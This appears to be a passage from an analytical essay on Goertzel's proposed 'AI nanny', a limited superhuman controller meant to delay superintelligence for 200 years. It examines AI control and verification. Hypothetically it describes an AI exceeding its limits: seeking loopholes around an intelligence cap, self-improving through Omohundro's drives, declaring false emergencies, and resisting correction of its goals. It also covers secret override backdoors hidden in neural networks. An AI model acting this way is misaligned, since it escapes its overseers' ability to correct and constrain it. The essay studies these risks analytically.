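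A nanny that stops anyone from building less restricted machines can't be beaten by them, so it avoids the defeat that Vinge predicted for machines bound by rules. The threat of a race would disappear, and so would the need to hurry. People might still compete to influence the nanny, for instance by campaigning to change what the majority wanted, but that kind of contest is much more familiar.

But Vinge's objection applies in full until the nanny is switched on. A commenter on Goertzel's essay thought the nanny would come too late, because other teams would build human-level AI at about the same time and some of these systems would be warlike. A project that spends years on inhibitions and mandates gives an advantage to competitors who don't, so the nanny can end the race only if its builders win it first or their rivals agree to stop.

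### Whether a safe nanny is much easier to build

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute the fourth premise in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They suggest that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a Friendly AI, which is Yudkowsky's name for the self-improving superintelligence he hoped to build. If they are right, a team that could build a safe nanny would almost be able to build the friendly superintelligence that the nanny is supposed to give us time to develop.

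The builders of a Friendly AI must state its goals precisely enough that a very capable machine won't do something dreadful in pursuing them. Muehlhauser and Helm, in another chapter of the same book, describe the usual concern that a self-improving AI could become too powerful to stop, which would be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. The nanny would get its power from the surveillance network and robots its builders gave it, so a badly stated goal would be dangerous in much the same way, even without an intelligence explosion.

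The nanny avoids some of the other problems. It doesn't have to keep its goals through many generations of radical self-improvement, a task Goertzel expects to raise thorny philosophical and technical problems. He thinks creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves uncertainty that can almost surely never be removed. By comparison, a nanny is "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project. Its builders also wouldn't have to work out a complete system of human values, since it would govern for a limited time and could consult majority opinion.

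Muehlhauser's argument in the dialogue casts doubt on even this advantage. He argued that a superhuman AI would notice when a hard-wired rule stopped it from achieving its goals more fully, and would look for a way around the rule. The nanny's limit on its own intelligence could well be such a rule, because the nanny has orders to help abolish disease and death and could do this faster if it were more intelligent. It might technically obey the limit by leaving its own mind unchanged and building a separate, much more intelligent assistant.

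Goertzel can reply that he lists the limit among the nanny's goals. A machine whose goal is to stay below a certain level of intelligence has no reason to look for a loophole, just as an honest accountant doesn't look for ways to steal from her clients. This is a good answer if the builders can express what they really want, which is for no much greater intelligence to appear anywhere, by any route, until the term ends. But then they have to state this goal precisely too and rank it against the goal of curing disease, which brings back one of the central problems of Friendly AI.

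So the objection is right about goals, but overstated if it means that a nanny is no easier to build. Keeping a machine roughly as it is should be easier than proving that it will still be friendly after a thousand redesigns. Goertzel's fourth premise could still hold in that form, but it is only about whether a nanny is easier to build, and Muehlhauser and Salamon are asking about a *safe* nanny.

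The difficulty also depends on what kind of AI the builders start with. Goertzel expected advanced AI to come from designs that incorporate explicit goals, such as his own project, OpenCog. He conceded that turning an AI into a nanny might be harder if its designers only weakly understood its representations, as they might with a close copy of the human brain. The leading systems of 2026 are closer to that harder case, because they are large neural networks that acquire most of their behaviour through training, and their developers can't directly read or edit a complete list of their goals. This makes his estimate that a nanny could be ready within a couple of decades look less secure, even though general AI capabilities have advanced quickly.

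### Misread goals

Even a nanny with well-meant goals might pursue them in a way that nobody wanted. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discusses a popular example, in which a machine told to make people happy forces everyone to have a dopamine drip connected to their brain.

Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such stories are logically incoherent. He thinks that if someone tried to build such an unstable machine, it would most likely detect the fault immediately. This argument has some force against a story in which the machine understands human wishes perfectly but doesn't realize that people would object to the drip. It is less convincing if the machine understands the objection but has a goal that gives it no weight, just as tobacco executives can understand why their customers want to live longer and still sell them cigarettes.

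Goertzel's nanny has two protections against this kind of failure. It must avoid results that a strong majority would oppose, and forced dopamine drips would surely be among them. It must also listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals. Goertzel admits that the nanny might misinterpret this last instruction too, and then closed-mindedly misapply the others. He calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution" and recommends gaining some understanding of how such a system behaves before giving it too much power.

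Trying the nanny out first is sensible, but the trials couldn't include the situation that matters most, in which nobody could stop it. A system with authority over one city knows, or could find out, that a national government can shut it down, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of what it would do without that check.

The instructions may also conflict. Suppose the nanny concludes that a new kind of brain implant threatens its control, but nine-tenths of humanity wants the implant. Its mandate to prevent threatening technologies requires a ban, while its inhibition against unpopular results forbids one. Goertzel doesn't say which takes priority. Putting the mandate first would leave the majority unprotected whenever it wants something the nanny considers a threat to its control, while putting the inhibition first could let a persuasive campaign bring the nanny down.

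### Secret overrides and irreversible mistakes

The people who build the nanny could secretly instruct it to obey them and nobody else. Goertzel answers that they would have good reasons not to, since anyone who suspected that a secret password existed might capture and torture them to get it. He adds that an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override less likely.

The threat of torture is a weak deterrent. People who suspected there was a password might kidnap the developers even if there wasn't one, since its absence is hard to prove. The danger would also end once the nanny was running, because the developers could then order it to protect them. An open project is a much better safeguard, since engineers from rival countries would have strong reasons to search one another's work for hidden commands. But they would have to understand the system well enough to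 recognise one. In a large neural network, a hidden command might be a learned response to some unusual phrase, with no line of code for an inspector to find.

A successful override would make the nanny an instrument of its builders, who would then head the singleton. The limits on the machine's intelligence would remain, but they would not restrain the builders' ambitions. These limits might even help the builders by keeping the machine from becoming clever enough to escape their control.

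Goertzel also imagines a critic who objects that someone might notice a fatal flaw in the whole approach only after the nanny had taken control, when nobody could undo it, and his complete reply is "Oops."

The nanny's open-mindedness wouldn't help if people discovered that they had given it the wrong goals, because it applies only to the possibility that the nanny is *misinterpreting* its goals. The nanny could confirm that it had understood the goals correctly and keep pursuing them. Its inhibition against changing its goals, which protects people from accidental drift, would also block a deliberate correction.

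An off-switch would allow a repair, but whoever held it could coerce the nanny, and others would fight for it. Several governments could share control of it, as Aguirre suggests for chip licences. Goertzel doesn't include an off-switch in his list. A shared switch would make a mistake less likely to last, but it would give those governments, acting together, the final say over the nanny. That may be acceptable, since they would at least have to agree before using it.

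The 200-year term is the only item on the list that would end a bad nanny's rule. But 200 years is a very long time to live with an error, and a flaw serious enough to ruin the world might also affect how the nanny interpreted its deadline.

### The cost of waiting

Goertzel considers the possibility that researchers learn how to build a friendly superintelligence only 20 years after the nanny takes over. He accepts that humanity would have to wait another 180 years and recommends patience, because people under a working nanny wouldn't be dying and would be having a pretty good time.

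He need not have accepted the delay, because his list requires the nanny to cede control *within* 200 years, which would allow a handover in year 20. To hand over early, though, the nanny would have to judge whether a machine much more intelligent than itself was really friendly. A fixed date avoids this judgement and prevents people from tricking the nanny into an early handover.

His reassurance about death assumes that a mildly superhuman machine could abolish it quickly. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If the nanny hadn't abolished death by year 20 and a friendly superintelligence could, each further year of waiting might mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. But launching the superintelligence early might kill everyone if it turned out not to be friendly. How long it is worth waiting depends on how much safer the later launch would be.

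The value of delaying superintelligence depends on what researchers could learn in the meantime. They could study human values, the mathematics of self-modifying systems and the behaviour of AIs up to the nanny AI's own level. They couldn't test their theories on a superintelligence, because the nanny would prevent them from building one. Some of the uncertainty about minds far more intelligent than ours might therefore not shrink at all during the nanny's rule.

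If nobody has solved the hard problems when the 200 years are up, Goertzel says, one possibility is to launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. But his list requires the nanny to give way to a *more intelligent* AI, without requiring that AI to be friendly. If the only candidate in year 200 were dangerous, a nanny that followed its instructions exactly would hand the world over to it.

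## Whether a limited controller could keep control

A controller that stops growing stays supreme only while everyone else remains less capable. Suppose that on some agreed scale it is ten times as capable as its strongest potential rival. The rival would catch up in about 24 years if it improved by 10 per cent a year, and in a little over three if it doubled its capability every year. Any leader whose growth levels off has this problem, but most leaders can at least try to grow again, while the limited controller has orders not to.

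The plan therefore has to limit both the controller's intelligence and everyone else's, and it fails if either limit is broken. If others exceed their limit, the controller must either exceed its own to keep up or lose control. A controller that exceeds its own limit may find it easier to restrain everyone else, but the world then has the runaway machine intelligence that the plan was supposed to avoid.

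Power can make up for some lack of intelligence. A government can control physicists who are much cleverer than its ministers because it has the police and the budget. A controller that held nearly all the world's robots and chips might survive a somewhat more intelligent rival. As AlexMennen argued, an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity without being much good at designing better AIs, so a limited controller might well be able to take power. To keep it, the controller would have to stop any rival from becoming so intelligent that its own lead in resources no longer made up the difference, and nobody knows how large a difference in intelligence that lead could offset.

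### Recognising a rival in time

Goertzel considers the objection that someone might build a technology smarter than the nanny without the nanny noticing. He replies that the nanny would be significantly smarter than people, and compares it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

This is a good answer if the people under the nanny have only their own brains to work with, because the nanny only has to notice a project while it is still crude, not understand a finished superintelligence. But people in an advanced economy would presumably have AI tools, and a research group whose tools were nearly as intelligent as the nanny would be much harder to supervise than a room of chimps. The nanny could ban those tools as well, but it would then have to limit everyone else to a level well below its own limit, and people would lose a lot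 of useful technology.

A more technical objection is that no general method exists for recognising a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases this claim on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can predict which will happen for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of the prediction.

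If someone had a perfect test for whether a program will harm people, they could use it to tell whether any given program T finishes. They would write a longer program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. This longer program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so testing it for harm would show whether T finishes. Turing proved that no test can do this for every program, so there can be no perfect test for harm.

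The same reasoning applies if the longer program starts a superintelligence instead of causing harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers all such cases. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort every program into one group or the other. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

The proof is sound, but it limits a controller less than the conclusion suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers can also write a program so that it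 is easier to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think a superintelligence couldn't be restricted in this way, because it would need a fully general programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that engineers could in principle build even a very capable AI so that it never runs arbitrary subroutines.

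That answer helps someone who is designing an AI more than it helps a controller. A controller has to judge programs written by other people, some of whom may not want their programs to be easy to judge. But it doesn't need a correct verdict on every program, because it can ban any that it can't clear.

Rice's theorem also doesn't account for how long a program takes. A program that took a billion years to answer each question would not outdo humans at much, so a sensible definition of superintelligence has to mention how fast the program works on a given computer. A tester can find out whether a program does something within a year on that computer by running it and watching. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit to find out. Running the program is little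 help if it might be a superintelligence, because the controller wants to prevent it from running.

### The cost of forbidding too much

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. If the rule is that a program must never perform a certain action, the gatekeeper can catch every violation by watching long enough. But no finite rulebook can approve every program that obeys the rule without also approving some that break it.

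One of his examples is a program that checks the even numbers greater than two in turn and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but mathematicians have not proved it, so nobody can certify that the program is safe. A cautious gatekeeper would ban the program, even though it is probably harmless.

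A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem. Pérez-Acle shows that any rulebook that never admits an unsafe program must leave out some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. A gatekeeper can still do its job, though, if it has a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases come from programs built to be difficult and seldom arise by chance.

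In practice, most of the overblocking would probably come from the controller's caution. Suppose people start ten million AI projects a year, ten of which would lead to superintelligence. The controller's test misses one dangerous project in a thousand and wrongly bans 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The controller would then ban about 100,000 harmless projects a year to stop about ten dangerous ones.

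Over the nanny's 200-year term, there would be 2,000 dangerous projects, and the chance of missing none of them would be only about 14 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of missing none, the test could miss no more than about one in 19,000. A stricter test would probably ban many more harmless projects. A missed project need not be a disaster, because the controller might catch it later. But Alfonseca and colleagues say that some errors will remain even in the best case, and a rate that looks tiny over one year may be too high over two centuries.

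One can put too much weight on the lack of a guarantee. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an early version of their paper, that people already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are confident for practical purposes. They add that it isn't obvious whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. A controller can't learn from its mistakes in the usual way if one serious mistake would end its control.

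The bans would also fall mostly on the most general and powerful programs, because those look most like a superintelligence. They might cover programs for designing medicines and experiments on how to keep very capable AI systems safe. Banning those experiments would be a serious problem for Goertzel, since the nanny's purpose is to give people time for that research, and a more cautious nanny would allow less of it.

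### Limits on computing power

A controller could limit computers instead of judging the programs they run. Aguirre's caps on total computation and speed would do this. Counting operations is much simpler than working out what a program might do. But researchers keep finding better algorithms, so any given capability requires less and less computation.

If the computation a superintelligence would need falls threefold a year, it falls 3^10, or about 59,000-fold, in ten years. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that include threefold and tenfold a year. The table compares these rates with a slower one. Its last column assumes that the limit starts at a hundredth of the computation a superintelligence would need.

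| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Fall over ten years | Time until the limit permits a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | about 1,000-fold | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | about 59,000-fold | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 10 billion-fold | 2 years |

A fixed limit therefore gets weaker every year, even if everybody obeys it. A controller that relied on one would have to be ready to hand over power or find another means of prevention within a few years.

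A limit that the controller tightens at the right rate can hold capability steady, but it applies to smaller and smaller computers. Aguirre's speed limit starts at 10^20 operations per second. If it were cut threefold every year, after ten years it would be about 1.7 × 10^15, roughly the combined speed of two H100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia launched in 2022. If it were cut tenfold every year, it would be 10^10, which is slower than an ordinary phone. Since the controller could hardly ban phones, it would have to find out which ones were running AI, and so would have to judge programs again.

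Tightening the limit would disrupt users less than it might seem. A hospital whose AI system became illegal could replace it with a more efficient one of the same ability. The main burden would be on the controller, which would have to watch a few hundred data centres at first and perhaps billions of devices later.

The computation needed for a given capability can't keep falling threefold a year for ever. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^27 operations today would need less than one after 57 years. The controller's prospects depend heavily on where the fall stops. If a superintelligence always needs a huge data centre, the controller can eventually stop tightening the limit and guard the data centres instead. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't have to use much power, but nobody knows how little a superintelligence could use.

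The controller might slow the fall by restricting research into better algorithms. That would give it more time, but it would then be forbidding a large field of mostly harmless work as well.

### How much the controller has to understand

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gave a reason to doubt that a simple controller can govern a complex society. Under the law of requisite variety, which he set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a regulator can keep outcomes steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

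In its simplest form, the law assumes that no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. The number of possible outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. A regulator with ten responses cannot reduce 1,000 disturbances to fewer than 100 outcomes. It would need 1,000 responses to guarantee a single outcome.

The law concerns how many different responses a controller has, not how intelligent it is, so a controller with a modest mind might still handle the disturbances that eight billion people could cause. A civil service staffed by people of ordinary ability can respond to an enormous range of situations. Similarly, a limited controller could run a million copies of itself, each of which knew one town or industry well. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a nanny's ability could come largely from a huge store of data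 and recorded solutions, which might make the nanny easier to keep safe. Such a system would do worst with problems nobody had met before, and people inventing new technologies would produce many of those.

The law's assumption also fails in a way that helps a controller. Cutting off the power stops a computer whatever program it is running, so a single response can deal with millions of different disturbances. A controller that only has to block one kind of event may need just two responses, allowing it and stopping it. It has to recognise the event, but it doesn't have to know how to run a hospital or end a strike. If it sorts activities into crude categories, it will stop many harmless ones.

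Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of nanny, which differ in how much they have to understand. The lowest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. A data-driven system is more capable, and for this they imagine an international project on the scale of a giant particle accelerator. They also mention an "AI king", a human upload that governs the world by thinking faster than everyone else. Another level is a police force of many narrow AI systems. Goertzel's nanny is the highest level, and they think people would have exactly the same trouble controlling it as any other strong AI. They hope there might be a middle path, where a weaker system could control research and people could still control the system.

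Goertzel gives his AI nanny jobs such as ending disease and scarcity, which need a far greater variety of responses than blocking other superintelligences does. A controller that only blocks them is more likely to succeed with a low limit on its intelligence, but it leaves people to deal with engineered diseases and nuclear weapons themselves. A controller could also make its work easier by simplifying the society it governs, for instance by permitting only a few approved types of computer. This would be consistent with Ashby's law, but many people would consider it a large sacrifice for keeping the controller's intelligence limited.

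### Pressure on the controller's own ceiling

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things. A system that chooses whatever best serves its goal will value energy and computing power, which help with almost any goal, and better reasoning, which lets it use those resources well. So it has a reason to gather resources and improve itself even if its designers didn't tell it to do either. Omohundro expected these drives to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

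Goertzel calls Omohundro's paper an instant classic but says its arguments are mainly evolutionary. He thinks they apply to an AI that competes for survival with others of roughly equal intelligence and power. The AI nanny would be stronger than any human, and one of its goals would be to keep things that way for 200 years. In his view, Omohundro's premises would apply only if somebody got past the nanny's defences and created a comparable AI, or if the nanny met alien minds.

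Omohundro's basic argument for growth applies without competition, though competition makes growth more urgent. A machine alone on an empty planet could calculate more digits of pi if it built more computers. The nanny's tasks are open-ended in the same way. A more intelligent nanny could cure diseases sooner and spot dangerous projects more reliably. In the earlier example, cutting its misses from one in 1,000 to one in 19,000 would raise its chance of a perfect record over 200 years from 14 to 90 per cent. If the nanny chooses the actions that best serve its goals, it has a strong reason to make that improvement, even without a rival.

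Goertzel has a better defence in his own design, because the nanny's inhibition against rapidly changing its intelligence is the kind of counteraction that Omohundro allows for. The inhibition only has to outweigh what the nanny would gain by growing, and it may do so easily when no rival is close. The gain is greatest when a rival is about to overtake the nanny, which is one of the cases where Goertzel makes an exception to the inhibition.

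The builders would have to decide in advance what should happen then. If the inhibition is absolute, the nanny lets the rival win. If the nanny may break it in an emergency, people must trust the nanny to judge what counts as one, and the nanny has a reason to declare emergencies too readily.

The builders could also try to stop the nanny from improving itself. Turchin and colleagues suggest making it out of many opaque neural networks, so that it couldn't easily redesign them, and making it too large to leak onto the internet. This might work for a while. But opaque networks are hard for people to inspect too, and a machine more intelligent than its builders might learn to understand them first.

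People would want a way to check that the controller was staying within its limits. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that another AI can't settle this, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and so needs its own supervisor, without end. He also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide, for every system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the system's next self-modification. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

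Like Alfonseca's result, this rules out a universal method but not a proof about one carefully built machine. Guards who control a machine's power supply may also be able to restrain it without auditing its mind. Still, the argument supports part of Goertzel's case. Inspectors who spent years examining a controller could rely on their findings for much longer if it stayed the same than if it kept rewriting itself.

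### People adapt to the controller

A controller that stayed the same would have to govern people whose behaviour changed. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour once a capable system starts to act, so the patterns it learned from past data stop holding. They argue that developers nevertheless train AI systems as if the rest of the world would never react to them. The paper is about AI systems in society generally, but a world controller would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a commercial product, since nobody could choose not to use it.

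Trivedi and colleagues call a system self-undermining if the change that most improves its results on past data makes its results worse in use. Their proof splits the effect of a change into the gain it would bring if nobody reacted and the loss caused by people's reactions. Suppose a controller gets better at predicting who will start a forbidden project, and would stop 12 more projects a year if nobody reacted. If people's reactions allow 15 projects a year to succeed that the old method would have stopped, the controller stops three fewer projects a year than before, even though its predictions were better on past data.

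Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more intelligent controller could predict the reactions as well. They argue that people also react to being predicted, so each side has to model the other's model of itself, and any real system must stop this modelling at some point. They point to financial markets, where decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts. In any case, a controller with limited intelligence can't count on becoming clever enough.

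The proof requires that the reactions harm the system, but some reactions would help a controller. If a ban deters people, the controller has fewer projects to stop. Control that doesn't rely on prediction is also less exposed to harmful reactions. A chip that needs a licence stops working without one, regardless of what anyone expected its owner to do. Trivedi and colleagues mention that tax authorities and taxpayers keep adapting to each other as audits become more automated, but governments still collect taxes.

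The argument does establish that a controller must keep learning. Its builders would have to let it acquire new knowledge and methods without letting it become more intelligent, and nobody has a precise way to separate the two. Each update would also weaken the assurance that inspectors got from examining the earlier version. A controller that never changed would be the most reassuring, but people would also learn to anticipate it best.

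The controller is faster than its opponents at first. According to Trivedi and colleagues, an AI system can make a policy change in days that would take an organisation months, while laws and customs may take years to change. This advantage shrinks if the controller's opponents also have fast AI systems.

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that an arrangement coordinates people only as long as they accept it, and that people who consider it illegitimate will resist it or withdraw. A controller with an army of robots could compel obedience for longer than a government that depends on consent. But resentment would increase the number of people who tried to defeat it. If there are ten dangerous projects a year, the controller that misses one in 19,000 has a 90 per cent chance of going 200 years without a miss. With a thousand a year, it would miss about ten on average over the same period.

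Some adaptation would make people easier to control and less ready to take over. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps than people who found their own way. Political judgement or scientific skill could weaken in a similar way over 200 years of supervision. People would then be worse at choosing the nanny's successor than those who built the nanny.

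### When a limited controller is coherent and when it is stable

A limited controller is coherent if it can obey all its instructions at once. Its builders must cap everyone else's capabilities low enough that no person, machine or alliance within that cap could defeat a controller at its own limit. The controller can obey orders both to stay supreme and never to grow only while the cap on others holds. If a rival exceeds the cap, the controller has to disobey one of those orders, so its builders must also decide whether its own limit takes priority over its other tasks.

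A controller that enforces a fixed limit on computation may give consistent orders and still lose control within a few years, because better algorithms could make it possible to build a superintelligence within the limit. Its stability depends on how far the computation needed for a superintelligence eventually falls, how many people try to build one, how much harmless activity the public will let the controller ban, and how long the controller has to last. If there are ten dangerous projects a year and the controller misses one in 1,000 on average, its chance of catching them all is about 82 per cent over 20 years and 14 per cent over 200.

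A limited controller would have the best chance of keeping control if it had a short term and a single task, and if a superintelligence needed an enormous data centre. Such a controller could be coherent and stable, and it might not have to be more intelligent than people. It would resemble Turchin's lowest level of nanny, and would do nothing about disease, scarcity or most of the other problems on Goertzel's list.

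A controller would be incoherent and unstable if its builders told it to remain supreme but kept its intelligence fixed and let people enhance their own minds without limit. Its instructions would eventually conflict, and once some of its subjects became intelligent enough to defeat it, it would stay in charge only because they allowed it to.
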